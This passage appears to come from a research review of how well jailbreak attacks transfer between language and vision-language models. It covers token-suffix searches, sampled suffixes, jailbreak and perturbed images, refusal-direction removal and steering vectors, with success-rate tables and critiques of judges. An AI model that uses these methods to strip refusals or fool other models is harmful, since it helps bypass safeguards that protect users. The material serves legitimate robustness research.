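GCG moves from one real suffix to another. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, let each position hold a blend of tokens during the search, with weights that add up to one. Small gradient steps then become possible, as they are for images. If $x$ is the list of weights at one position, a step multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient and rescales the result:

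$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x \odot \exp(-\eta\,\nabla L)}{z}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\eta$ is the step size, and $z$ rescales the weights so that they sum to one. For example, if two tokens each have weight 0.5, their gradients are −10 and 10, and $\eta$ is 0.1, the new weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The attack updates all positions at once, and extra terms in the loss push each blend towards a single token. At the end, the attack picks the token with the largest weight at each position.

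The tests used 50 requests from each of four collections. In the white-box tests with a separate suffix for each request, the method beat GCG on all five models, though sometimes narrowly, with success rates of 20.5% against 13.5% on Llama 2 and 50.5% against 47.5% on Falcon. The next table compares the method's white-box and transferred success rates.

| Target | White-box, suffix per request | White-box, suffix per collection | Transferred from Llama 2 | Transferred from Vicuna |
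|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5% | 12.5% | – | 16.5% |
| Vicuna | 31.5% | 37.5% | 23.0% | – |
| Falcon | 50.5% | 25.5% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| Mistral | 60.0% | 52.0% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| MPT | 45.5% | 30.0% | 26.5% | 29.0% |

Suffixes from Vicuna seem to work almost as well as the universal white-box suffixes on Falcon, Mistral and MPT, and 4 points better on Llama 2. On Falcon, they trail tailored suffixes by 26 points. The study does not report rates without a suffix, so some of the close matches may be due to requests that the models would have answered anyway, as existing errors probably contributed to the close matches in the medical-image comparison.

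The 16.5% figure for transfer from Vicuna to Llama 2 also conflicts with other work. Meade and colleagues found no increase for this pair, and Eddoubi and colleagues found no successes in 100 requests. The search method or the prompt format may explain the difference, but nobody has yet compared the methods on this pair under the same conditions.

### Sampling a hundred suffixes

In *SALSA*, Rajput, Subramanyam and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had produced on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, then sampled new suffixes from it instead of searching at attack time. They attacked only other models, so all their results measure transfer. With 100 suffixes per request, at least one worked for 96% of requests to Llama-2-13B and for all requests to Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. At least one also worked for every request to three newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B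 and OLMo-3.1-32B.

A single sampled suffix worked on only 5% of requests to Llama-2-13B. Repeated tries explain most of the additional successes. The middle column below shows the success rates expected if each try independently had a 5% chance of working.

| Suffixes per request | Expected from independent 5% tries | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 54% | 48% |
| 25 | 72% | 73% |
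| 50 | 92% | 84% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

The generator's main advantage is speed. It produced 100 suffixes in about 0.04 seconds, while a single GCG run took roughly six minutes. It also does more than reproduce its training set. On a harder commercial model, suffixes sampled from the generator succeeded on 45% of requests, compared with 32% for 100 suffixes drawn directly from the original 1,686, though the difference is uncertain because the test used only 100 requests.

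The study also allows a rough estimate of the transfer gap at one try and at 100. With one suffix per request, GCG run directly on Llama-2-13B succeeded on 22% of requests, against 5% for a sampled transferred suffix, a ratio of 0.23. With 100 tries, a different generator trained on suffixes from Llama-2-13B reached 99%, against 96% for transferred suffixes, a ratio of 0.97. The attacks differ in more than which model the suffixes came from, so the ratios are only indicative. Still, Llama-2-13B looks well protected from other models' suffixes when the attacker has one try, and hardly protected when the attacker has 100.

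### The judge's share of the result

Making many tries per request also gives the judge more chances to record a false success, and one is enough to count the request as answered. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends checking a judge as the experiment uses it, including when its verdicts are used to select the successful reply. Four people rated a sample of 20 replies from the sampling experiment and gave them an average of 4.26 out of 5 for harmfulness, so false positives cannot explain most of those successes. The rival generator's replies, which the judge had also passed, averaged 3.79 for harmfulness and only 3.62 for relevance to the request.

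Even when an attack gets only one try, the choice of judge can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares the verdicts of automated judges with those of humans on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges were usually right when they flagged a reply, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If 40 of 100 replies were harmful, the classifier would report a success rate of about 47%, and the chat model that caught the fewest harmful replies would report about 3%.

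Differences in scoring must account for part of the spread in white-box rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B. Zou and colleagues report 56% for tailored suffixes, using scoring that Meade and colleagues describe as a search for refusal phrases. Biswas and colleagues report 13.5%, but they required two judge models to agree, one of them by a wide margin. Phrase matching also gave clearly higher rates than a safety classifier in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), which optimizes suffixes to imitate a steering vector. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that even evaluation methods built on the same judge model differ substantially in accuracy.

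The choice of judge can change some attacks' scores more than others'. In one test on Llama-2-13B, Rajput and colleagues scored the same attacks with two judges. A baseline that manipulates the target's output probabilities scored 28% with one judge and 65% with the other, while their sampled suffixes scored 85% and 97%. The difference between the two attacks was therefore 57 points with the first judge and 32 with the second.

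## Experiments with image attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text. An attacker who alters the picture avoids the awkward search over tokens that text attacks require. The first large experiments found almost no transfer of jailbreak images between models, although researchers had good reason to expect it because attacks on image classifiers and some jailbreak suffixes do transfer. Other work found that slightly altered photographs made commercial models describe things that were not in the picture, which seems hard to reconcile with the earlier result.

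### From pixels to the language model

A common design has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A projector, typically a small neural network, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then reads them alongside the vectors of the user's words. With $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector and $L$ for the language model, the reply to an image $x$ and a text $t$ is

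$$L\big(P(E(x)),\, t\big)$$

An image attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, and a white-box attacker computes the gradient backwards through the language model, the projector $P$ and the encoder $E$. The language model receives the image only as $P(E(x+\delta))$, a list of vectors that need not match any real words, much like a soft prompt. Developers usually train a projector to connect an existing encoder to an existing language model, so two systems can share both of these large parts but have different projectors.

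### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models of this design, 18 of which they built themselves. They searched for a single image that would raise the probability of a harmful answer $a_n$ to every request $q_n$ in a set, on every attacked model $m$:

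$$-\sum_n \sum_m \log p_m(a_n \mid q_n, x)$$

The search could use any image of 512 by 512 pixels and ran for 50,000 steps. Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how harmful and useful it was, and the team rescaled the ratings to 0% to 100%. A score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of the requests succeeded.

Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images against 30 models, one model at a time, and jailbroke every one within 500 steps. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. They then optimized images on three different sets of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set, even on requests not used in the optimization, but did not jailbreak any model outside the set.

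Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is because an image can take so many possible values. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible values, while their images had about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With that many options, a search can find an image that exploits a separate weakness in each of the eight models, rather than one they share.

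Image attacks did transfer between near-copies of a model. When the target had the same starting parameters as the attacked model and some extra training data, the attack raised the target's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image optimized against a model after one pass through its training data had nearly lost its effect on that model after three passes, scoring about 40%, compared with 30% for an ordinary image. Images optimized on eight close relatives of a target scored close to the maximum on most targets.

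Even that attack failed on one closely related model. The model's developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas the other models had only the joint stage. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends critically on how the projector passes images to the language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined an earlier report of successful transfer by Niu and colleagues, which counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success and gave no success rates for unattacked models. When they sent one of the report's example requests to the same target model without an image, the model gave a nearly identical answer.

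In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon, a family of models that convert a picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list and process them together with text tokens. The conversion involves rounding, which blocks the gradient, so the team trained a small network to replace that step during the attack. A single image then jailbroke Chameleon-7B on 72.5% of 80 requests. The same image failed on every request with Chameleon-30B. With LLaVA-1.6 it succeeded on 10.0%, one more request than the 8.8% that model answered without an attack.

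The 72.5% overstates what the image could do, because the team measured it with the replacement network still in place. With the ordinary conversion restored, the success rate of images made the same way for individual requests fell from 70.0% to 0% on Chameleon-7B itself. Images that fail on the unmodified surrogate provide little evidence about transfer. A second version of the replacement network allows a fairer test. Images made with it for individual requests still worked 47.5% of the time on the unmodified Chameleon-7B, but they also transferred poorly, with success rates of 0% on Chameleon-30B and 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6.

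Text suffixes transferred better than images, though not consistently. A suffix that Rando and colleagues optimized on ten requests to Chameleon-7B succeeded on 41.3% of requests to LLaVA-1.6, but one optimized on 20 requests succeeded on only 7.5%, below the rate with no attack. No suffix exceeded 6.3% on Chameleon-30B. They report white-box rates only for Chameleon-7B, so the gaps between white-box and transferred success on LLaVA-1.6 and Chameleon-30B are unknown.

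### Attacking after the projector

Gupta and colleagues compared text and image attacks on 16 of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. They ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on two surrogate models at a time and tried each suffix on the other 14, with no picture in the prompt. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one target and on none to another. Transfer tended to be stronger when the target had the same language model as one of the surrogates. The image encoder made little difference, as expected without a picture.

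Some of this transfer was therefore between fine-tuned versions of one language model, which is an easier test than transfer between independently developed models. The contrast with images still holds, because Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between systems with the same language model.

Gupta and colleagues then attacked the projector's output vectors. They computed $h = P(E(x))$ for a picture, searched for a change $\delta$ that made the language model comply when it received $h + \delta$, and applied $\delta$ at the same point in other systems. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that ordinary jailbreak images fail to transfer because of something between the pixels and the projector's output. The results for the model with the separately trained projector also suggested this.

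Adding $\delta$ to the activation $h$ does not provide a jailbreak image that transfers. It requires write access to the target's activations, and there may be no image that produces $h + \delta$ in either system.

The same experiment complicates the group's explanation that attacks on activations transfer only between models with similar activations. Gupta and colleagues found that no two systems had similar activations just after the projector when given ordinary pictures, yet the attack transferred at that point. A likely reason is that transfer depends on how the rest of the system responds to a vector. Two copies of one language model can respond similarly to the same vector even if their projectors turn the same picture into very different vectors. Comparing activations on ordinary pictures would not reveal this similarity.

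The group's analogy between images and changes to activations also has a limit. In the proof, the attacker adds one fixed vector to two models with different coordinates, but in an image attack, the target's own encoder and projector process the altered pixels.

The analogy is therefore most useful for attacks that exploit the peculiarities of one projector. An attack that changes something both encoders recognize, such as whether the picture appears to contain a dog, could still transfer.

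### Changing what a model describes

Experiments on commercial models support this possibility. Gupta and colleagues cite *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), as an example of transfer with specific targets rather than with one image for all requests. The M-Attack papers report the same kind of transfer in detail.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which uses three public CLIP encoders as surrogates and needs no projector or language model. The attacker chooses a photograph $x$ to alter and a second photograph $x^{*}$ whose content the target should describe instead. Each step takes a random crop of both, enlarges the crops to full size, and adjusts the pixels of $x$ to make the encoders' outputs more alike:

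$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\Big(E_j\big(c(x+\delta)\big),\; E_j\big(c'(x^{*})\big)\Big)$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are the random crops, and no pixel value may change by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Without cropping, the altered image matched the chosen one most closely on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often, because it had overfit to the surrogates.

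Li and colleagues scored each attack by asking the target model to describe both the altered image and the chosen image. A language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as success. An older attack without cropping succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o under the same limit, so chance resemblance between descriptions cannot explain M-Attack's 95% success rate.

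Two later methods improved on it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients from one step to the next were almost perpendicular, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of $K = 10$ crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crops' deviations from the mean have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

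$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.1, for example, ten crops would cut the variance to at most 19% of its original value. The method also matches the altered image to a few pictures similar to the chosen one.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the representation similarity between CLIP encoders and the encoders of open vision-language models, meaning how alike their activations are on the same inputs. Some pairs of late layers were more alike than the two final layers, which earlier attacks had relied on. Their O-Attack therefore matches several late layers at once, and uses captions as well as images. The similarity measure ignores rotations, so two models can score high without sharing coordinates. An image attack doesn't require shared coordinates, because each encoder processes the pixels itself.

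The table gives success rates with a pixel limit of 16. The results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 are from Li and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues tested the GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the same protocol, and Nie and colleagues tested the remaining three with a stricter threshold.

| Target | Similarity required | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95% | – | – |
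| Gemini 2.0 | 0.3 | 78% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.3 | 29% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 40% | 60% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 40% | 61% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 85% | 97% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.5 | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack did worse on the GPT-6 models than on GPT-4o, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5. Success also depended heavily on the attack method. Across ten commercial models, M-Attack had an average success rate of 36.2% and O-Attack 77.1%, with the same three surrogates, pixel limit and judge. Testing with M-Attack alone would have missed more than half of the successes possible with those surrogates.

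The criterion for success is loose, and the attack usually moves the description towards the chosen scene without reproducing it. Li and colleagues also labelled each chosen image with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the target model's description. On GPT-4o, the description contained more than half of the keywords in 54% of cases and all of them in only 13%. With M-Attack-V2, all the keywords appeared in 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

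These results look much better than those of the chosen-label attacks on ImageNet classifiers, partly because a description, unlike a label, can be partially correct.

Success also depends on how much each pixel may change. Lowering the limit from 16 to 8 reduced M-Attack's success rate from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o, and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5. At a limit of 4, the rates were 26% and 1%. On six newer commercial models, O-Attack's average success rate fell from 81.4% at a limit of 16 to 47.7% at 8.

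When the white-box rate is unknown, a high transferred rate still limits how large the transfer gap can be. O-Attack succeeded 95.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, so a perfect white-box attack could do at most 4.5 points better. LLaVA models use CLIP-based encoders, which makes CLIP an unusually good surrogate for them. On Seed 2.0, the most resistant of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested, O-Attack succeeded 49.2% of the time, so the gap could be as large as about 51 points.

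O-Attack also works when models answer questions about an image instead of describing it. In tests by Nie and colleagues, it reduced six commercial models' average accuracy on questions about the original pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. Making GPT-5.5 reason at length before answering did not help. The attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of reasoning.

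### Overriding a refusal and changing a description

These results are consistent with the failures to transfer jailbreak images because the attacks have different goals. Developers train these models to describe photographs, so the attack only has to change what a photograph appears to contain. The 97% success rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not show how often an image could make that model comply with a harmful request. Changing a description can still affect safety when a decision depends on it. Nie and colleagues found that altering unsafe pictures led commercial models to judge them safe.

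A jailbreak image has to change how the language model treats requests that may have nothing to do with the picture. Different image encoders learn to represent many of the same things in photographs, but compliance isn't something an ordinary photograph shows. The search for a jailbreak image therefore probably has to rely on quirks of a particular encoder, projector and language model.

Several other differences between the experiments cannot be the main cause. The jailbreak images had no tight pixel limit, which should have made them more effective than the altered photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image meant to work for all requests may be especially specific to one model, but the images that Rando and colleagues made for individual requests also failed to transfer. Strong refusal training doesn't explain the failures either, because Schaeffer and colleagues saw no transfer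 even to systems whose language models had no safety training.

The search method may explain why the jailbreak images failed to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized their images without random crops, and attacks on image descriptions also mostly failed without them. They say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a jailbreak image designed to work across requests and models, which suggests that at least some of the earlier failures were due to the method. Running both kinds of attack on the same open models, with the same crops and pixel limit, would show how much of the difference comes from the attack's goal and how much from the search method.

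## Experiments with steering vectors and soft prompts

Gupta and colleagues attacked vision-language models by directly changing activations just after the projector, and the attack transferred to other systems. Steering vectors and soft prompts allow cleaner tests on text-only models, because the experimenter chooses exactly which vector to insert and where. The experimenter can insert the same vector into a second model unchanged or first translate it into that model's coordinates, and these two procedures have given very different results.

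### Adding and removing a direction

The length of a steering vector $v$ depends on the model and the prompts, so *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) scales it to length one before adding it at every token position. A single number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Removing a direction is a different operation. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, removal subtracts whatever part of each activation lies along it:

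$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

If the activations at two tokens have components of 6 and 2 along $\hat r$, adding the vector with $\alpha = -6$ leaves 0 and −4, which overshoots on the second token. Removing the component along $\hat r$ leaves 0 at both tokens. Removal has no strength to tune, and stretching or reversing the vector doesn't change the result.

When the removed direction comes from another model, its effect therefore depends only on its angle $\theta$ with the target's refusal direction $\hat r$. An activation lying entirely along $\hat r$ keeps $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of its refusal component. This is 19% at a cosine of 0.9 and 75% at a cosine of 0.5, so removing a moderately similar direction may have little effect.

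Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, largely suppressed refusal of harmful requests. They removed it at every layer and token position. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Their attack on Llama-2 7B built the removal permanently into the weights. Its success depended heavily on the system prompt, so even a direction computed on the target model itself can leave most refusals in place.

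### Steering the model that supplied the vector

Measuring a transfer gap requires a dependable white-box result, and steering does not always provide one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* links reliability to how consistently the activation differences from separate pairs of examples point the same way. This is geometrically plausible. If the differences are scaled to length one and have an average pairwise cosine of $\rho$, the mean of a large number of them has an average cosine of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the individual differences. This falls from 0.8 when $\rho$ is 0.64 to about 0.32 when $\rho$ is 0.1, where the vector points well away from the change that a typical example needs.

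The same vector can also protect a model against one kind of prompt and make it more vulnerable to another. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried to defend models against jailbreak prompts by adding each model's own refusal direction while it answered. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, this cut attack success from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictate the opening of the reply, but only from 81.5% to 30.0% for role-play prompts, which ask the model to play a character. On Mistral-7B, it raised the success of role-play prompts from 63.5% to 78.0%.

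The wording of the replies may explain this. In the role-play test on Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 steered replies opened with the kind of disclaimer that accompanies a refusal, compared with 13 before steering, but some of them then complied. A judge that searched for refusal phrases would have counted nearly all of these as refusals. The vector reliably changed how the replies began, but not necessarily the rest of their content.

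Results also depend on where in the model the researcher records the activations. Each layer computes a new output and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a direction estimated from the new output with one estimated from the residual stream, adding both at the same strength. On Falcon-Mamba, attack success was 6.0% with the direction from the new output and 100.0% with the direction from the residual stream, but the 100.0% arose because the model's text had broken down and the judge counted broken text as compliance. Directions from the residual stream did work over a narrow range of strengths, so these failures do not contradict Arditi and colleagues, but they show that the difference in strength between a vector that has no effect and one that breaks the output can be small.

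A model may represent harmfulness clearly without having a direction that controls refusal. In Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model, a simple classifier reading the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. But adding the refusal direction did not make the model refuse at any strength that left its text coherent. The model had received little safety training and rarely refused anything, so it had little refusal behaviour to amplify.

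Bosco and Srinivasan cite three studies that describe refusal as occupying several dimensions, including Winninger's 2025 work on models that reason before answering. If so, a single vector captures only part of refusal, and removing that vector may leave enough for the model to keep refusing.

### Soft prompts on eight independent models

Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts to test unchanged vectors. They placed 80 learned vectors before the request and adjusted them by gradient descent until the attacked model was likely to produce a harmful answer, much as a suffix search adjusts real tokens. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, the search adjusts 327,680 numbers.

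A soft prompt fits a second model only if both use vectors of the same length. The team therefore grouped eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families by their number of activations per token. Two models had 2,048, three had 4,096 and three had 5,120. The team attacked each model five times from different random starts and tried each soft prompt on the other models in its group. They used requests that the search had not used, had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how helpful and harmful the replies were, and recorded how much the rating rose.

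Soft prompts that raised the rating on the attacked model almost never raised it on another. Gupta and colleagues attacked every model directly, so the failures cannot simply mean that the targets resisted all soft prompts. However, the attacks were unstable, and some runs had so little effect even on the model they were computed on that they cannot be used to test transfer. The researchers acknowledge that this instability limits their conclusions about language models.

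The comparison with text is also weaker than it could be, because it relies on the 2023 success of suffixes transferred from Vicuna to commercial models rather than on suffix attacks against the same eight models. Tests on 13 open models showed that suffixes often fail to transfer too. Testing suffixes and soft prompts on the same models would show how much of the failure to transfer comes from using vectors and how much from the choice of models.

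The second half of the experiment supports their explanation better. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saved a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. Soft prompts computed on one checkpoint consistently worked on others, including those trained on different datasets, and many worked as well as on the checkpoint they came from. The method was the same as before, so nothing inherent to soft prompts prevents transfer. However, these checkpoints are closely related, and the result resembles the transfer of jailbreak images between near-copies of a vision-language model.

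### Cosine and CKA

To see whether similar activations explained the difference, Gupta and colleagues ran pairs of models on 100 passages of web text and compared their activations in two ways. The first measure, the average cosine between the two models' activations for the same passage, was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned checkpoints and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

The second measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two models treat the same passages as similar to one another. Put each model's 100 activation vectors in the rows of a matrix, $A$ for one model and $B$ for the other, and let $K = AA^{\top}$ and $L = BB^{\top}$ hold the products between every pair of passages. Then

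$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}$$

CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned checkpoints, but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for unrelated models. Some pairs of models therefore looked almost identical by this measure even though soft prompts failed to transfer between them.

The two measures disagree because CKA ignores rotations. If the second model's activations equal the first model's activations multiplied by a rotation $Q$, so that $B = AQ$, then $L = AQQ^{\top}A^{\top} = K$ and CKA is exactly one. The cosine can still be zero, for example if $Q$ turns every vector through a right angle. Transferring a steering vector unchanged requires the two models to share coordinates, which the cosine measures. A high CKA suggests only that a suitable map between their activations might exist.

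This is only a suggestion, partly because the formula above, as Gupta and colleagues give it, omits the usual step of subtracting each model's mean activation. If all of a model's activations share one large component, every entry of its product matrix is nearly the same. Two such models would have a CKA near one even if their activations were otherwise unrelated.

### Learned maps within a family

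Bello and colleagues fitted a map from the activations $h_S$ of a surrogate to the activations $h_T$ of a target on the same text:

$$h_T \approx A h_S + p$$

The matrix $A$ converts the coordinates and $p$ is a constant shift. The experiments used two Gemma 2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and 2,304 activations per token, and the other with 9 billion parameters and 3,584 activations per token. The map was fitted on ten million tokens of general text for base models, plus recorded conversations for chat models.

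The shift should drop out when the map is applied to a steering vector, because the vector is a difference between two means:

$$(A\mu_+ + p) - (A\mu_- + p) = A(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = Av$$

Bello and colleagues give the formula $Av + p$, which would add the same constant, $p$, to every steering vector, whatever behaviour it was for. If their program follows the formula, some of the vector's effect could come from that constant. A map from the smaller model can also produce vectors in at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

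For refusal, they computed vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and had GPT-4.1 judge the steered replies. They report that the translated vector had the same effect as a native vector computed on the target model, in both directions between the two models. But each point on their curves averages only 15 samples. With success rates near 50%, two methods measured on 15 samples each would have to differ by about 36 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The test shows that translated vectors can suppress refusal, but it could have missed a sizeable difference between translated and native vectors.

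A second test used multiple-choice questions about various behaviours and measured how far steering shifted the larger model's preference between two answers. The effects of native and translated vectors were highly correlated on most tasks. This test can detect smaller effects than a yes-or-no verdict on 15 replies, but a shift in preference between two given answers may not carry over to free text.

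Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, obtained a map between models without recording any activations. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final activation with a stored vector for each token, and the closest matches become the most likely next tokens. Models of different sizes in one family share a vocabulary, so each token has a stored vector in each model. The researchers sampled 100,000 tokens, fitted a matrix that turned one model's stored vectors into another's, and used it to translate steering vectors from inner layers.

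Steering vectors can work because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a vector inserted at an inner layer may persist to the end and favour particular tokens. On Llama 3 8B, vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion versions usually followed the same trend as the model's own vector across seven behaviours. In tests with 1,199 prompts on GPT-2 models, translated vectors reduced toxic text about as much as the models' own vectors in most cases.

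One of the seven behaviours was called refusal, but in a sample question about whether there is a God, one of the answers is to decline to give an opinion. Success on such questions is weak evidence of success on harmful requests. Lee and colleagues found much weaker agreement between the stored token vectors of different Gemma 2 models, so the shared geometry was not universal. Bello and colleagues nevertheless moved steering vectors between two Gemma 2 models with a map fitted on activations, so the transfer apparently does not require similar token vectors.

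In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on a nonlinear map. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team fitted it on the same data that supplied the steering vectors and had mixed or negative results with affine maps, the kind that Bello's team used. Fitting a map on those data makes success less informative, because the map has to get only one contrast right. A map fitted on general text would not be expected to preserve refusal unless the two models represent it in corresponding ways.

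### From transformers to Mamba models

Bosco and Srinivasan tried translation between models with different designs. Llama and Mistral are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba instead keeps a running summary that it updates at each token. Without translation, the refusal directions of a transformer and a Mamba model had a cosine of 0.01, which by the formula above would leave almost all of the refusal component in place.

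The attack fits a linear map from the surrogate's activations to the target's, using a shared set of harmful and harmless prompts. It then uses the map to translate the surrogate's refusal direction and removes the translated direction from the target. The table gives attack success on 200 harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak prompt.

| Surrogate | Target | Nothing removed | Native direction | Translated direction | Random direction | Transfer gap |
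|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mistral | Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 5.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 16.5 points |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% | −10.0 points |
| Falcon3-Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% | −4.0 points |
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% | −28.5 points |

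With 200 requests, a difference of less than about 10 points between two of the larger rates could be chance. The translated direction was therefore clearly worse than the native one in only one row, and clearly better in the last. Incoherent replies do not explain the better result. At least 77% of replies were coherent wherever the translated direction did better, so the last row would still show 56% even if the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success. A difference of means is not the most effective direction that someone with full access could find, so its success rate is not a reliable measure of the target's true white-box rate.

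The fitted map tended to turn any input towards the target's refusal direction, and one random vector had a cosine of 0.515 with that direction after mapping. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore removed each random vector's component along the refusal direction before testing it. This random control rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would stop the model from refusing. It cannot establish that the translated direction's effect came from the surrogate, because the map itself may have supplied the refusal component.

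To deal with this, they repeated the test with a map that could only rotate. The translated directions from Llama and Mistral then produced attack success rates of 44.0% and 45.0% on Falcon-Mamba, close to the 41.5% from Falcon-Mamba's own direction. Results were less uniform on two other architectures. On RWKV-6, removing the translated direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction also raised it to 32.3%. On Zamba2, which mixes attention with Mamba layers, intervening on the Mamba layers raised the rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, while intervening on the attention layers raised it only to 16.7%.

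For any two directions, some rotation carries one onto the other, so Bosco and Srinivasan overstate their case when they argue that a rotation cannot create the target's refusal direction. They also fitted their rotation on prompts that differed in exactly the relevant way. Their better evidence comes from leaving out one category of harmful prompt at a time. They fitted the rotation and a classifier for harmful prompts on seven categories and tested them on the eighth. The categories that were easy or hard for the target's own classifier were also easy or hard for the translated one, which beat a version with mismatched prompts in all 16 tests. A rotation that only matched two directions would be unlikely to produce these results.

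The rotation also had to be accurate. When they fitted it without first putting the activations on a common scale, the translated directions had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 with the target's own directions, and removing them barely changed attack success. Removal would leave a share $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of the refusal component, which is 54% in the first case and 88% in the second. After rescaling, the cosine was 0.998 and less than 1% would have remained.

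An automated judge can overstate an attack's success. A rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba gave 92.5% attack success on Mistral, but only 3.0% of the replies were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan rightly left this result out of their evidence for transfer.

### Forty-two pairs of models

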